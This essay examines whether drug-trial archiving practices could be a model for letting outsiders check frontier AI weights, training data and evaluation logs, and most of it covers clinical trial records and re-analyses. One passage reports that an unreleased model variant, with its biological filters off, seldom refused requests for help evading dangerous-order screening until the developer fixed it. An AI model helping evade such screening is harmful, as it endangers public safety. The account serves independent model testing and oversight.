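# Archiving Model Weights, Training Data and Evaluation Logs So That Outsiders Can Check Frontier AI Results: How Far the Drug-Trial Precedent Carries

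## What an archive is for, and the argument from drug trials

A research archive is a lasting, indexed store of the records behind a published result, kept so that others can check the result later. Such archives already exist for drug trials. Drug companies must keep detailed records of the people they test a drug on. Regulators can recompute the results from those records, and outside researchers can often apply to use them.

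Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, has no such settled arrangement. The strongest models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are proprietary. The developer tests its own model, publishes the scores and its safety conclusions, and usually keeps the model, training data and detailed test records in-house. An archive of all three, open only to qualified outsiders, might let people check the published results much as they check drug trials. How far the comparison holds depends on what each kind of archive contains, who may use it and how.

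### From patients' records to a published result

A drug trial begins with a protocol, which sets out how the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) will run it, and a statistical analysis plan, which sets out how statisticians will calculate the results. Clinic staff then record observations about each participant, such as blood pressure, a scan or a heart attack. Some observations require judgement, such as a radiologist's reading of a tumour's size from an X-ray. *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2015), a report by an expert committee of the US Institute of Medicine, describes the next steps. Staff enter the observations in a database, check them against the source documents, correct errors and compute further variables such as age. When the trial is over, they lock the dataset against further changes. If the trial was blinded, so that the investigators did not know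 who was taking the drug, staff normally add that information only after the lock. The statisticians then run the planned analyses. The results go into journal articles, which draw on a small part of the data. If the company wants approval to sell the drug, the results also go into a clinical study report, an internal report that it submits to a regulator. These reports often run to thousands of pages, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Discussion Framework for Clinical Trial Data Sharing* (2014).

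The Institute of Medicine considers it good practice to keep a locked copy of the data used in an analysis, and preferably the computer program too, so that someone can repeat the analysis. But that copy reflects many earlier decisions, and may show no trace of error or fraud in the handling of the raw records. Auditors have uncovered fraud by going back to the raw records after noticing oddities in the cleaned data. The Institute's committee still advised against sharing raw records routinely, because they are bulky, sensitive and unnecessary for most purposes, and preferred to consider requests case by case. So even in medicine, someone has to decide how far back the records behind a result should go.

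Some people use "trial-level data" to mean everything a trial recorded, but statisticians who pool the results of many trials often mean one total or average per trial. For example, Tierney, Fisher and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of aggregate and individual participant data approaches to meta-analysis*, compared survival figures from published reports with figures from individual patients' records in 18 cancer reviews "at both the trial and meta-analysis level", that is, first for each trial and then for the pooled result. *Participant-level* data is the record of each person. *Servindo a Dois Mestres*, a Portuguese-language article on pooling statin studies, gives the example of every patient's cholesterol before and after treatment. Checking a trial's result takes participant-level data, because recomputing an average requires the individual values.

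### From weights to a line in a system card

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone with the weights and the right software can run the model. A toy model that predicts the rent of a flat as 300 plus 12 for every square metre has two weights, 300 and 12. A frontier model has many billions. Training changes the weights repeatedly, and a checkpoint is the weights as they stood at one moment in training or at one release.

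An archive indexed by product name would not reliably identify checkpoints, because one name can cover several. When OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 Sol model in August 2026, ChatGPT subscribers got the new version while users of Codex, the company's coding agent, stayed on the old one. Both versions had the same name, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes them by month of release. The same ambiguity affects comparisons over time. The figures for older models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) come from "recent snapshots" of those models and may differ slightly from the figures OpenAI published at their launch.

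Training data is everything a model learned from, such as web pages or office work that professionals produced for the purpose. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and more than a billion images, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The sources include Common Crawl (a public collection of web pages), material from partner organisations, data from people's use of ChatGPT and Codex, and synthetic data that earlier OpenAI models generated. The summary is a seven-page form made up mostly of ticked boxes and general descriptions. Having it instead of the training data is roughly like having a trial's totals instead of its patients' records. Nobody could use it to rebuild the model or find out whether a particular test question was in the data.

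A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, giving test results and safety conclusions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, covers biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, the model's capacity to improve AI itself, and safeguards. One result of the kind these reports give is GPT-6 Astra's score of 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a public test built around the ways clinicians use AI. To produce it, testers load a checkpoint, fix the settings and put the test's questions to the model. A second language model, GPT-5.4 in the intended procedure, marks each answer against criteria that physicians wrote. Astra's average mark was 68.2. Because long answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction was about 3.5 points, leaving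 64.7. The evaluation log is the item-by-item record of this process. Each entry would hold a question, Astra's answer, any tools it used, the grader's verdict on each criterion, the settings and the score.

Any reader of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) can check the subtraction, because the table gives both the average mark and the average length, but the reader has to take the 68.2 on trust. That matters a little more than usual here, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page of 3 September, gives 63.4 for the same model on the same test. On 22 September OpenAI revised the HealthBench values in the system card to correct "a misconfiguration", which its note does not describe. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is 2.9 points on the launch page and 4.2 in the revised card. The difference is small, and the correction favoured the company's newer model only by undoing a mistake that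 had counted against it. But an outsider cannot tell which answers or marks changed, or whether the second run was free of faults. An outsider who could compare the two evaluation logs could probably find out in an afternoon.

In this comparison, the model corresponds to the drug and the test questions to the patients. The evaluation log is the closest thing AI has to participant-level data. AI has an advantage here, because anyone who holds the checkpoint can put the same questions to it as often as they like, while patients cannot rejoin a trial as if they had never taken the drug.

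### Four things that "archiving" can mean

Proposals to "archive" a trial or a model can mean any of four arrangements. *Retention* means the developer or sponsor keeps the records itself. *Deposit* gives someone else a copy, or control over a copy. *Controlled access* lets approved outsiders use the records under conditions, and *public release* lets anyone obtain a copy.

A drug trial's data can be retained, deposited and placed under controlled access without the public ever being able to download them. The sponsor retains the data by locking the dataset and storing it on its own servers. If it then applies for approval, it must deposit a clinical study report and participants' records with the regulator, but this doesn't give other scientists access. The Institute of Medicine found that regulators received participants' records that were not routinely shared with the wider research community.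 The sponsor may later offer controlled access through a platform such as the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, where researchers submit a proposal, sign a data use agreement and work with the records on a secure system. Joseph Ross of Yale explained at the workshop behind the National Academies' *Reflections on Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2020) that this arrangement is meant to protect patients' privacy and stop the data from spreading.

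The order is not fixed. A sponsor can grant controlled access without depositing a copy anywhere. For instance, it can run an analysis on a researcher's behalf and hand over only the output, an option the Institute of Medicine listed.

AI developers already give some outsiders controlled access, at least before a launch. SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological misuse, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public did. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one checkpoint, including one that had no biological safeguards and was never released. Another early variant, with the external biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every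 time. The testers found a real fault in a model that was not yet public, which suggests that outside checks can work without public release. But testing a model does not preserve it, so someone who doubted the finding next year could repeat the test only if somebody had kept the early variant.

Much disagreement about AI archives comes from switching between the four meanings. The risk that criminals could run a stolen or published model is a strong objection to public release, but a much weaker one to retention, since the developer holds the weights anyway. But if a developer only promises to retain everything, outsiders still have nothing to examine.

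### The argument from precedent

Drug companies also have trade secrets and confidential records, and outsiders can nevertheless check many of their results without the records becoming public. An archive of weights, training data and evaluation logs, the argument goes, could do the same for frontier AI. The conclusion needs five premises:

1. Developers' reports need checking against the underlying records.
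2. The stored artefacts are enough to check them.
3. Outsiders can know that the archive is complete and unaltered.
4. Outsiders can use the archive without public release.
5. Somebody can compel deposit.

The argument can fail in two ways. AI may differ from medicine in a way that makes a premise false, or the drug archives may do less than their reputation suggests, which would weaken the precedent. The consequences depend on which premise is false. If the first is false, there would be no reason to build an archive. If the second or third is false, an archive could exist but could not settle a dispute. If the fourth is false, the only options would be secrecy and publication. If the fifth is false, the archive would be voluntary, and the developers with the most to hide would be the most likely to be missing from it.

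Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case for the first premise in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a position paper addressed to one of the main machine-learning conferences. They argue that the claims with the gravest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. They say that to evaluate a statement that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, a reader needs the prompts, the judging procedure, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model, but that developers typically withhold the prompts and leave out the instructions to the raters. This shows that outsiders cannot check such claims, but not that the claims are wrong, so someone who trusts the developers could accept all of it and still see no need for an archive.

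The second premise is that the archive holds everything essential. In drug trials, participants' records are close to useless without the protocol, the analysis plan and preferably the code. SecureBio's variants had the same checkpoint but behaved differently under different safeguards, so for some claims the weights alone would be the wrong thing to test. The third premise is that the files can be trusted. The sponsor or its investigators usually lock a trial dataset themselves, and an outsider who receives a file years later needs some reason to believe that it is unchanged and complete.

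Vishwarupe and colleagues are themselves only partly optimistic about the fourth. They propose that developers publish what is safe and show the rest to a confidential panel. But they accept that some evidence may be too dangerous even for the panel to see, such as working tests of how far a model helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Developers could still mention such evidence, but could not use it to justify a release.

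Medicine's record on the fifth premise is mixed. Regulators can demand participants' records because a company cannot sell its drug without approval. Outside the approval process, the power to compel sharing is much weaker. The Institute of Medicine conceded that no single authority could enforce its recommendation on what trial data to share and when. Rebecca Li, who ran the data-sharing platform Vivli, told the National Academies workshop that a nonprofit platform can make sharing easier but cannot provide the incentive to share. She thought funders, universities and publishers were the ones who could provide it.

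## How drug-trial records are kept, submitted and shared

The law sets how long drug companies must keep a trial's records and what regulators may see. Other researchers' access depends mostly on what companies agree to share.

Suppose a company tests a new blood-pressure drug in American and European clinics. Participant 1047 has a systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading) of 155 at the start and 142 twelve weeks later. Different rules apply to those two readings at the clinic, at the company, at the regulator and on a data-sharing platform.

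### What the company and the clinics must keep

Record-keeping starts with animal studies, before any participant enrols in a trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the laboratory to keep an archive of the raw data, the protocol, the final report and most specimens. The archive must have an index, storage conditions that slow decay and a named person in charge, and only authorised staff may enter, according to the FDA's *Records and Reports*. If the study director corrects the final report, a signed and dated amendment must give the reason. If the laboratory goes out of business, the archived material goes to the sponsor, and the FDA must be notified in writing.

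An AI developer could adopt most of these rules unchanged, but the retention periods are a weaker model. The FDA requires the laboratory to keep its records only for the shortest of several periods, which include two years after approval and five years after the company submits the results. If approval took one year, the laboratory could discard everything three years after submission, when the drug had been on sale for at most two. The US Environmental Protection Agency has almost the same archive rules for studies of industrial chemicals, but the eCFR's *Records and Reports* sets periods of five or ten years. For pesticides, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Retention of records* applies the longest of several periods, one of which is the whole time that the sponsor holds a permit. The pesticide rule is better for anyone who wants to check a result, because doubts about a product often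 arise only after people have used it for a while.

The common standard for human trials comes from ICH, a body in which regulators and drug companies agree on technical rules. Its guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), lists essential records, which are roughly anything an inspector would need to judge how staff ran the trial and whether the results are reliable. They include the signed protocol, the master randomisation list (which assigns participants to the drug or the comparison), the clinic's source records, the data with a note of every correction, and the paperwork from the final cleaning before analysis. Any later change to these records must be traceable.

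The company and the clinic keep separate files, and whoever created an original record generally keeps it. The clinic keeps the chart with 155 and 142 on it, while the company keeps its database and statistical work. Some records with confidential details stay only at the clinic. This division protects participant 1047's privacy. It also makes tampering harder, because an inspector can compare the company's number with the clinic's. An AI developer that tests its own model may hold every copy of the log, leaving no second set of records to compare it with.

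ICH leaves the retention period to local law, and the periods vary widely. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) requires the company and the investigator (the doctor in charge at a clinic) to keep a "master file" that can be used to verify how they ran the trial and the quality of the data. Article 58, *Archiving of the clinical trial master file*, requires them to keep the file complete and legible for at least 25 years after the trial ends. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2005/28/EC* (2005) had required only five. Britain has made the same change for trials whose sponsors applied on or after 28 April 2026, according to the British regulator MHRA's guidance, *Archiving and retention of clinical trial records*. The FDA requires human-trial records for only two years after approval.

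This does not help a university researcher who wants to see the readings, because Article 58 allows only staff appointed by the sponsor to access the archive and gives only the authorities a right to request its contents.

### What the regulator receives

When the company applies for approval in the United States, participant 1047's readings reach the FDA as rows in tables that follow a common format from CDISC, a standards organisation. IntuitionLabs' *A Guide to CDISC Standards* (2025) describes the format's two layers. The first, SDTM, sorts data from the clinic into standard tables. The vital signs table would have one row for participant 1047's reading of 155 and another for the 142. The second layer, ADaM, holds datasets ready for analysis, where the same person might have a single row with a change of −13. ADaM datasets must be traceable to SDTM, so a reviewer who doubts the −13 can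 find the two readings behind it. The reviewer could also find out if participant 1047 had missed the last visit and the company had used an earlier reading instead.

The FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2026) gives instructions for preparing these files. The guide is not binding, so a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. However, companies must submit standardised data for trials that began after 17 December 2016.

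The FDA has also given instructions on the software programs behind the analyses since at least 2016. With the data and the programs, its statisticians can rerun the company's main analysis and then change the assumptions. If 300 people took the drug, 60 dropped out and the other 240 had an average fall of 10 points, a company that averaged only those 240 would report 10. A statistician who assumed that the 60 had not improved would get 8. Totals are enough for that calculation, but a more realistic one needs each patient's data, because it estimates each dropout's final reading from that person's earlier readings.

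European regulators, by contrast, can ask a company for participant-level data but do not routinely receive it in a form they can analyse. Companies send summaries, or list individual patients' data in PDF files. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new drugs for the whole EU, acknowledges in *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* that this can hinder analysis. In 2022 EMA began a pilot in which selected companies could volunteer structured datasets. It aimed for about ten applications over two to three years and had five by December 2023, according to EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*. Of the participants who answered a survey, 83% saw some benefit for assessing drugs, especially in complicated applications or where a drug's benefits barely outweighed its risks. These are the opinions of participants in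 a small pilot, so they are weak evidence of better decisions.

The pilot is more informative about what it takes to use such data. EMA found that European regulators knew little about the data standards and needed more statistical programmers. Its staff and the national agencies also disagreed about which software to use and where to store the data. A regulator with the legal power to ask for records may still lack the people to analyse them, and this is probably true of a new AI regulator too.

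The European Commission's proposal to reform EU medicines law would have companies routinely submit participant-level data with a first application. Parliament gave the reform final approval on 25 November 2026 (*New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*, The Brussels Times, 2026), but the new law applies only from 2028 (*Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, EMA). Until then, European regulators will usually check the blood-pressure trial by reading the company's tables and asking the company questions.

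### How an outside researcher gets access

A researcher who suspects that a drug works less well than the company reported can ask for the trial data because the industry has promised to share it. The main European and American drug industry associations adopted principles for sharing trial data in July 2013, and these took effect in January 2014. *A landscape analysis for responsible transparency and clinical data disclosure* (Stolk and Huiskes-Berends, 2024), which the same associations paid for, classifies the platforms that companies use to share this data as voluntary. The best known are YODA, which mostly handles trials by Johnson & Johnson; ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR), which GlaxoSmithKline started in 2013 and other companies soon joined; and Vivli, which opened in 2018 to universities and charities as well as companies.

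All three work in much the same way, and speakers at the National Academies workshop in 2019 described the steps. At YODA, the researcher searches a catalogue for the trial, then submits an application that lists everyone on her team and their funding, describes the analysis in detail, and states when she will finish and how she will report the results. YODA takes about two weeks to review whether the scientific purpose is clear, whether the data can answer the question and whether the answer would be of general use. Meanwhile, the company checks whether it can supply the data and protect patients' privacy.

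She then signs a data use agreement, a contract that limits what she may do with the data. This is the slowest step and often takes three months or more. Once both sides have signed, she logs in to a secure system and works with the data there. YODA posts her request on its website so that other scientists can compare what she planned with what she publishes. This protects the company from a critic who tries twenty analyses and reports the worst one. The same rule makes sense for AI archives, since someone with a full evaluation log could just as easily search it for an embarrassing result.

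A locked system is usually adequate for checking one trial. Combining several is harder, because researchers often cannot move one company's data to the platform that holds another's. Some platforms are less strict and, according to Stolk and Huiskes-Berends, let approved researchers download data for a limited time.

The company's influence over these decisions has been contentious from the beginning. CSDR and its member companies originally chose the panel that reviewed proposals, and people did not see it as independent. In 2015 CSDR approached the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, about running the panel, and Wellcome took over. Vivli also uses the Wellcome panel, though some of its members prefer their own panels. An independent panel can judge only the science, while the company still decides which trials to list and what its sharing policy covers.

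YODA had rejected no requests by late 2019, although it had closed some because the data was unavailable. Vivli publishes a list of refused requests, with the company and the reason for each. As of April 2026, the list includes several proposed checks on trials or trial data. Regeneron turned down a re-analysis of survival results from major cancer trials because the request fell outside its sharing policy. Pfizer turned down a re-analysis of a trial of two antifungal drugs, saying that legal, contractual or consent terms prevented further sharing. Boehringer Ingelheim refused a dataset to researchers who wanted to measure how easily someone could identify patients in publicly available trial data, also because the request was out of scope. Each refusal may have been reasonable, but the companies based them on their own policies or their obligations to others, and no reviewer of the science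 could have overruled them.

Companies also pay for most of this data sharing. YODA runs on a Johnson & Johnson research grant made through Yale. Vivli charges its members, following the Institute of Medicine's principle that those who benefit from sharing should contribute to the cost. A company that stopped paying would break a public commitment but probably no law.

Access can also come late. Bristol Myers Squibb shares trial data through a platform at Duke University, but only two years after the database lock. That wait is tolerable for a drug, which may stay on the market for decades, but a frontier AI model may have several successors by then.

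Researchers who need data from many trials can wait far longer. Ventresca, Schünemann and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis*, report taking six and a half years to collect and analyse data on the use of heparin, a blood thinner, in cancer patients. Only two of their 19 studies went through CSDR. For the others they wrote directly to the investigators or sponsors, and getting each dataset took from four months to four years. Much of the delay came from sponsors who were hard to reach or kept changing their policies. The researchers began in 2012, before most of the platforms existed, so their experience reflects the old system more than the new one.

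### Hiding the patients

Before the company shares participant 1047's readings with an outsider, it has to de-identify them, which means changing the data so that nobody can easily work out who the person is. Removing the name is not enough, because someone who knows that a neighbour was in the trial could look for a participant of the right age, sex and country. A guess has a one in eleven chance of being right if eleven participants match, but if only one matches, the searcher can read the neighbour's whole medical record. Companies therefore replace the participant number, put ages into bands, shift or delete dates, and remove unusual details. Rebecca Li of Vivli told the National Academies workshop that rare diseases are especially hard to disguise.

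Each of these changes makes the data a little less useful for checking. Without dates, a researcher cannot fully test whether clinics assigned patients to treatments in the proper order, or whether a heart attack came before or after the first dose. Stolk and Huiskes-Berends point out, however, that a company can leave more detail in the data when it controls who sees it. A dataset on a secure platform can therefore be better evidence than one anyone can download.

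How much de-identification AI records need depends on the artefact. An evaluation log made from invented test questions may need none, because it doesn't describe real people. Training data that includes people's conversations with a chatbot would need a great deal, and the text of a conversation can't be grouped into ranges the way patients' ages can.

### Protecting trade secrets

Trial records also contain information that a company would rather keep from competitors, such as plans for new uses of the drug or details of the study's design. The platforms protect this information through contracts and by screening requests. Vivli's list of refused requests has a category for projects with a commercial or litigious aim, and it includes a request to Pfizer for 16 studies on antidepressants and placebo.

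The law also protects the company by limiting what rivals can do with its trial data, even if they have it. In the EU, for eight years a competitor may not rely on that data to get its own version approved, as the legal article *The EU Pharmaceutical Package* explains. The 2026 reform kept that period. Since 2019, Canadian regulations have specified when clinical information in a drug application stops being confidential business information, and Health Canada can publish it after a final decision, according to Stolk and Huiskes-Berends.

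These protections work partly because a rival with all the data from the blood-pressure trial would still have to manufacture the pills and get permission to sell them. But a rival who obtained a model's weights could start using the model the same day, so a rule against relying on someone else's data would do little to protect a developer whose weights had leaked.

### What anyone can read

EMA goes beyond controlled access by publishing part of what companies send it. Under its Policy 0070, it began releasing in 2016 the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply for EU-wide approval, and companies cannot opt out. The release includes the clinical study reports, after the company has anonymised the patient data and EMA has considered any requests to black out commercial secrets. A member of the public could read how the company ran the blood-pressure trial and how far the average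 pressure fell.

Stolk and Huiskes-Berends recount that EMA suspended publication in December 2018, when Brexit forced it to cut back its work, and began a gradual restart only in September 2023. The restart covered new active substances first, and it also included drugs EMA had rejected and applications companies had withdrawn. Including these is valuable because companies have little reason to publicize those trials.

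Policy 0070 was also supposed to have a second phase, in which EMA would release participant-level data, but EMA has never begun it. The public can therefore read the average results, and perhaps spot a suspicious method in the study report, but anyone who wants each participant's data has to ask the company or a data-sharing platform.

An older rule, Policy 0043, lets people request documents that EMA holds. After companies began submitting whole datasets in the pilot, EMA met with an industry group in November 2022 to discuss how the policy would apply to those datasets. It later published a paper, EMA (2024), to clarify its practice. A developer asked to deposit its weights with a public body would also want to know how such a policy would apply to the weights before handing them over.

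## What re-analysis of drug trials has found, and how seldom it is done

In a few well-known cases, re-analysing a trial from its stored records has shown that doctors were relying on a misleading account of a drug. But researchers rarely use the archives to re-analyse trials, and when they do, they often confirm the original result.

### Study 329

In 2001 Martin Keller of Brown University and colleagues reported that the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) was safe and effective for depressed 12- to 18-year-olds. Their evidence came from Study 329, a trial sponsored by SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). The trial's 275 participants took either paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo for eight weeks.

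Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) re-analysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* and concluded that paroxetine was neither safe nor effective for these patients. GSK had already put the clinical study report on its website. It let the researchers use the participant-level data on a secure online system and, after some negotiation, added about 77,000 pages of case report forms, on which clinic staff had recorded what happened to each patient.

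The clinical study report was enough to find out whether paroxetine worked. The protocol, which GSK had posted with the report, listed two main measures of success, one of which was the change in a patient's score on a standard depression scale. Scores fell by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference of 1.6 points was not statistically significant, and it was smaller than the 4 points the company had set in advance as clinically meaningful.

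These figures agreed with the company's own. The dispute was about which measures should count. Keller's team reported a significant benefit on only four measures, none of which the protocol mentioned. According to the company's report, these measures came from an analysis plan staff had drawn up about two months before anyone knew who had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of that plan but did not receive it. An archive cannot settle this kind of dispute without a dated analysis plan, even if its data are complete.

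Counting the harms took much more work. Three counts of the patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour gave different totals:

| Who counted | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and colleagues, in the 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The company, in its clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Le Noury and colleagues | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The company had classified most of these events as "emotional lability", which a reader could easily take to mean moodiness. Le Noury and colleagues reclassified the events from the clinicians' original wording, without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They also included the period when patients were coming off the drug, which the company seems to have treated differently. They acknowledged that other choices, especially about three of the cases, would change the totals. Two of them had worked on lawsuits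 against GSK over paroxetine, so it helps that they published tables detailed enough for a sceptic to redo the count.

The case report forms recorded side effects that were left out of the company's tables. For the 31 paroxetine patients whose forms the researchers read, the forms recorded 159 events and the tables listed only 136. About half of the 23 omitted events were psychiatric. The researchers read the forms of only 93 of the 275 patients, which took about a thousand hours. The secure system showed one page at a time and did not allow printing or notes, so in practice only one person could read the forms. At least 1,000 pages were missing. In one form, a single sheet marked pages 114 to 223 as missing, with no reason given.

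Controlled access was therefore awkward but adequate for recomputing averages, and barely usable for reading long documents. Evaluation logs for AI models can also include very long transcripts, so an archive of them would need good search and annotation tools as well as good security.

*No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) reports that an FDA official reviewed Study 329 in 2002, before the re-analysis, and judged it "a failed trial". That year, American doctors wrote over two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents, although the FDA had not approved the drug for them. The New York State attorney general sued GSK in 2004 for suppressing and misreporting trial data, as *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, some of which concerned the promotion of paroxetine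 for adolescents.

The journal put no warning on the 2001 article until 30 September 2025, by which time other researchers had cited it 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking a retraction, and the journal had still not finished its own review, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The regulator had recognised the problem within about a year of publication, but this did not correct the article doctors were reading.

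### Tamiflu and a bone-growth protein

Researchers spent years trying to get the trial records for oseltamivir, the flu drug that Roche sells as Tamiflu. In 2006 Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published a review that covered the drug's effect on complications such as chest infections. It used an earlier analysis of ten company-sponsored trials, only two of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. When updating the review, Cochrane's reviewers asked Roche for the data needed to reproduce that analysis. Roche first declined and then sent a selection of files, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. The reviewers concluded that their earlier evidence on complications might be unreliable.

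By then European governments had spent a great deal of money stockpiling the drug during the 2009 flu epidemic. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, a polemical article, describes billions of euros as wasted, which goes further than the early evidence did. At that stage the reviewers had shown only that nobody outside the company could confirm the claimed benefit, which was a good reason not to rely on the claim but didn't prove it false.

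Roche agreed to give password-protected access to the full study reports, but Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, described trying and failing to get them. The reports eventually became public, and researchers preparing a 2023 analysis, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, could get them from an open database run by the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ).

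These reports were worth pursuing because journal articles leave so much out. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments, checked documents from its own drug assessments for 12 basic items, such as how the investigators had assigned patients to groups and what side effects they saw. Clinical study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items and journal articles on 46%, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*. IQWiG also had trouble getting reports on the antidepressant reboxetine, and the manufacturer supplied them only after intense public debate. Such pressure can work for a famous drug, but it is not a reliable way to get records in general.

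Medtronic's trial data reached outsiders through YODA, the Yale platform. The company sold rhBMP-2, a bone-growth protein that surgeons use to fuse vertebrae instead of grafting bone from the patient's hip. In 2011 a critical review reported complication rates of 20% to 70%. US Senate staff also began an inquiry and found that Medtronic had been heavily involved in drafting and editing journal articles by its physician consultants, as *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2* recounts. Two teams working through YODA then independently reviewed the evidence and published their results in 2013.

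Neither team found a benefit large enough to matter much to patients. One found somewhat better fusion and less pain but called these gains clinically insignificant, while the other found no consistent difference in fusion. The first team considered the evidence of a higher cancer risk inconclusive. The second found a statistically significant increase after two years but urged caution because the cases were so varied. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* describes the second team's overall verdict as the more negative.

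Since both teams had Medtronic's data, much of the disagreement probably came from their methods and judgement. With only one team, doctors would have seen one of these conclusions and could not have known how much it depended on who did the analysis. Having two teams analyse the data would also make sense for an AI safety claim that depends on judgement, such as whether a model's answer is dangerous.

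### How often re-analysis changes the result

These three cases are a poor guide to how often trial reports mislead, since researchers chose them because something already looked wrong. In *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data*, Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues (2014) searched the medical literature up to March 2014 for every published re-analysis of participant-level data that addressed the same question as the original trial. They found only 37, of which 13 (35%) led to a different conclusion about which patients doctors should treat, or how many.

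Of the 13 re-analyses that changed a trial's conclusions, nine implied that doctors should treat more patients, one implied fewer, and three pointed to different patients. Entirely independent researchers carried out only five of the 37 re-analyses, so most were not attempts by outsiders to expose an exaggerated benefit. Journals may be more willing to publish a re-analysis that changes a conclusion, in which case 35% is too high for trials in general.

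Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018) avoided that last problem in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* by choosing the trials before anyone knew how the re-analyses would turn out. They took all the trials they could find that had been submitted to the BMJ or *PLOS Medicine* after those journals made data sharing a condition of publication. By coincidence, there were again 37. They obtained usable data for 17 of them (46%), although every author had agreed to a policy requiring sharing. Seven teams never answered, two agreed and then went silent, and six refused, and none of them gave privacy as the reason.

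Naudet and colleagues fully reproduced the main results for 14 of the 17 datasets. In two others they found small discrepancies that did not affect the conclusion. In one of these, the original team had counted repeated events in the same patient as separate observations. The article on the remaining trial did not describe its methods clearly enough for anyone to repeat them.

This result calls for caution for two reasons. Researchers who are confident in their work may be more willing to share it, and most of these trials had no industry funding. More importantly, Naudet and colleagues worked from cleaned data, in which the original teams had already classified events and corrected errors. They cited Study 329 as a case where those earlier steps mattered. Study 329 might well have passed a test like theirs, because the company's arithmetic was right and the problems were in the choice of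 outcomes and the labels on side effects. An AI archive could have the same weakness if it kept each answer's score but not the answer itself.

The first obstacle to re-analysis is still getting the data. In 2016 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors proposed requiring public sharing of trial data, but in 2017 it required only a statement of plans for sharing data. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) compared 65 surgical trials from before this policy with 65 from after it, and found no association between the policy and data sharing.

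Drug companies have been no more forthcoming with some of the trials that matter most, the main trials behind applications to sell drugs in Europe. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* had to class 52 of these as non-reproducible solely because the researchers were denied the data. In a companion project on 62 trials already listed on the sharing platforms, the researchers had permission to use the data for 90%. A platform listing seems to make a large difference, but companies decide which trials to list.

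Re-analysis is not easy even when people from the original trial cooperate. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data*, a case study from March 2026, describes a successful attempt to reproduce one trial from shared data. It took several teams a substantial amount of time, and they relied on a clinician and a study coordinator who had worked on the original trial and could have refused to help. For an archive to be useful years later, its notes would need to be good enough to replace that help.

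### How often anyone checks

Few early projects on the sharing platforms set out to verify trial results, although the platforms' supporters had hoped outsiders would do so. Ann Marie Navar and colleagues at Duke University studied three of the platforms: YODA, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com and the one for Bristol Myers Squibb's trials. These offered 3,255 trials and had received 234 proposals, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA* (2016). Of the 113 projects with a completed data sharing agreement, five aimed to validate a trial's main result. Only one of the 113 had led to a publication by then.

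Review panels had rejected only 6.8% of the proposals that reached them, so refusals do not explain these low numbers. Most researchers wanted to ask new questions, such as which patients respond best to a drug. Re-analysis remained rare as the platforms grew. By about 2021, four of the main platforms had together approved 586 requests, only four of them to re-analyse or corroborate an earlier finding.

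The platforms are much busier now. On 1 October 2026 Vivli (2026) listed 8,711 studies and had received 2,233 requests, of which it counted 1,054 as approved, 281 as denied and 865 as withdrawn by the researcher. These categories must overlap, because they and the requests still in progress add up to more than 2,233. Even so, researchers have withdrawn far more requests than companies have turned down. Vivli does not report why researchers withdrew requests, though the months of negotiation over data use agreements may be one reason.

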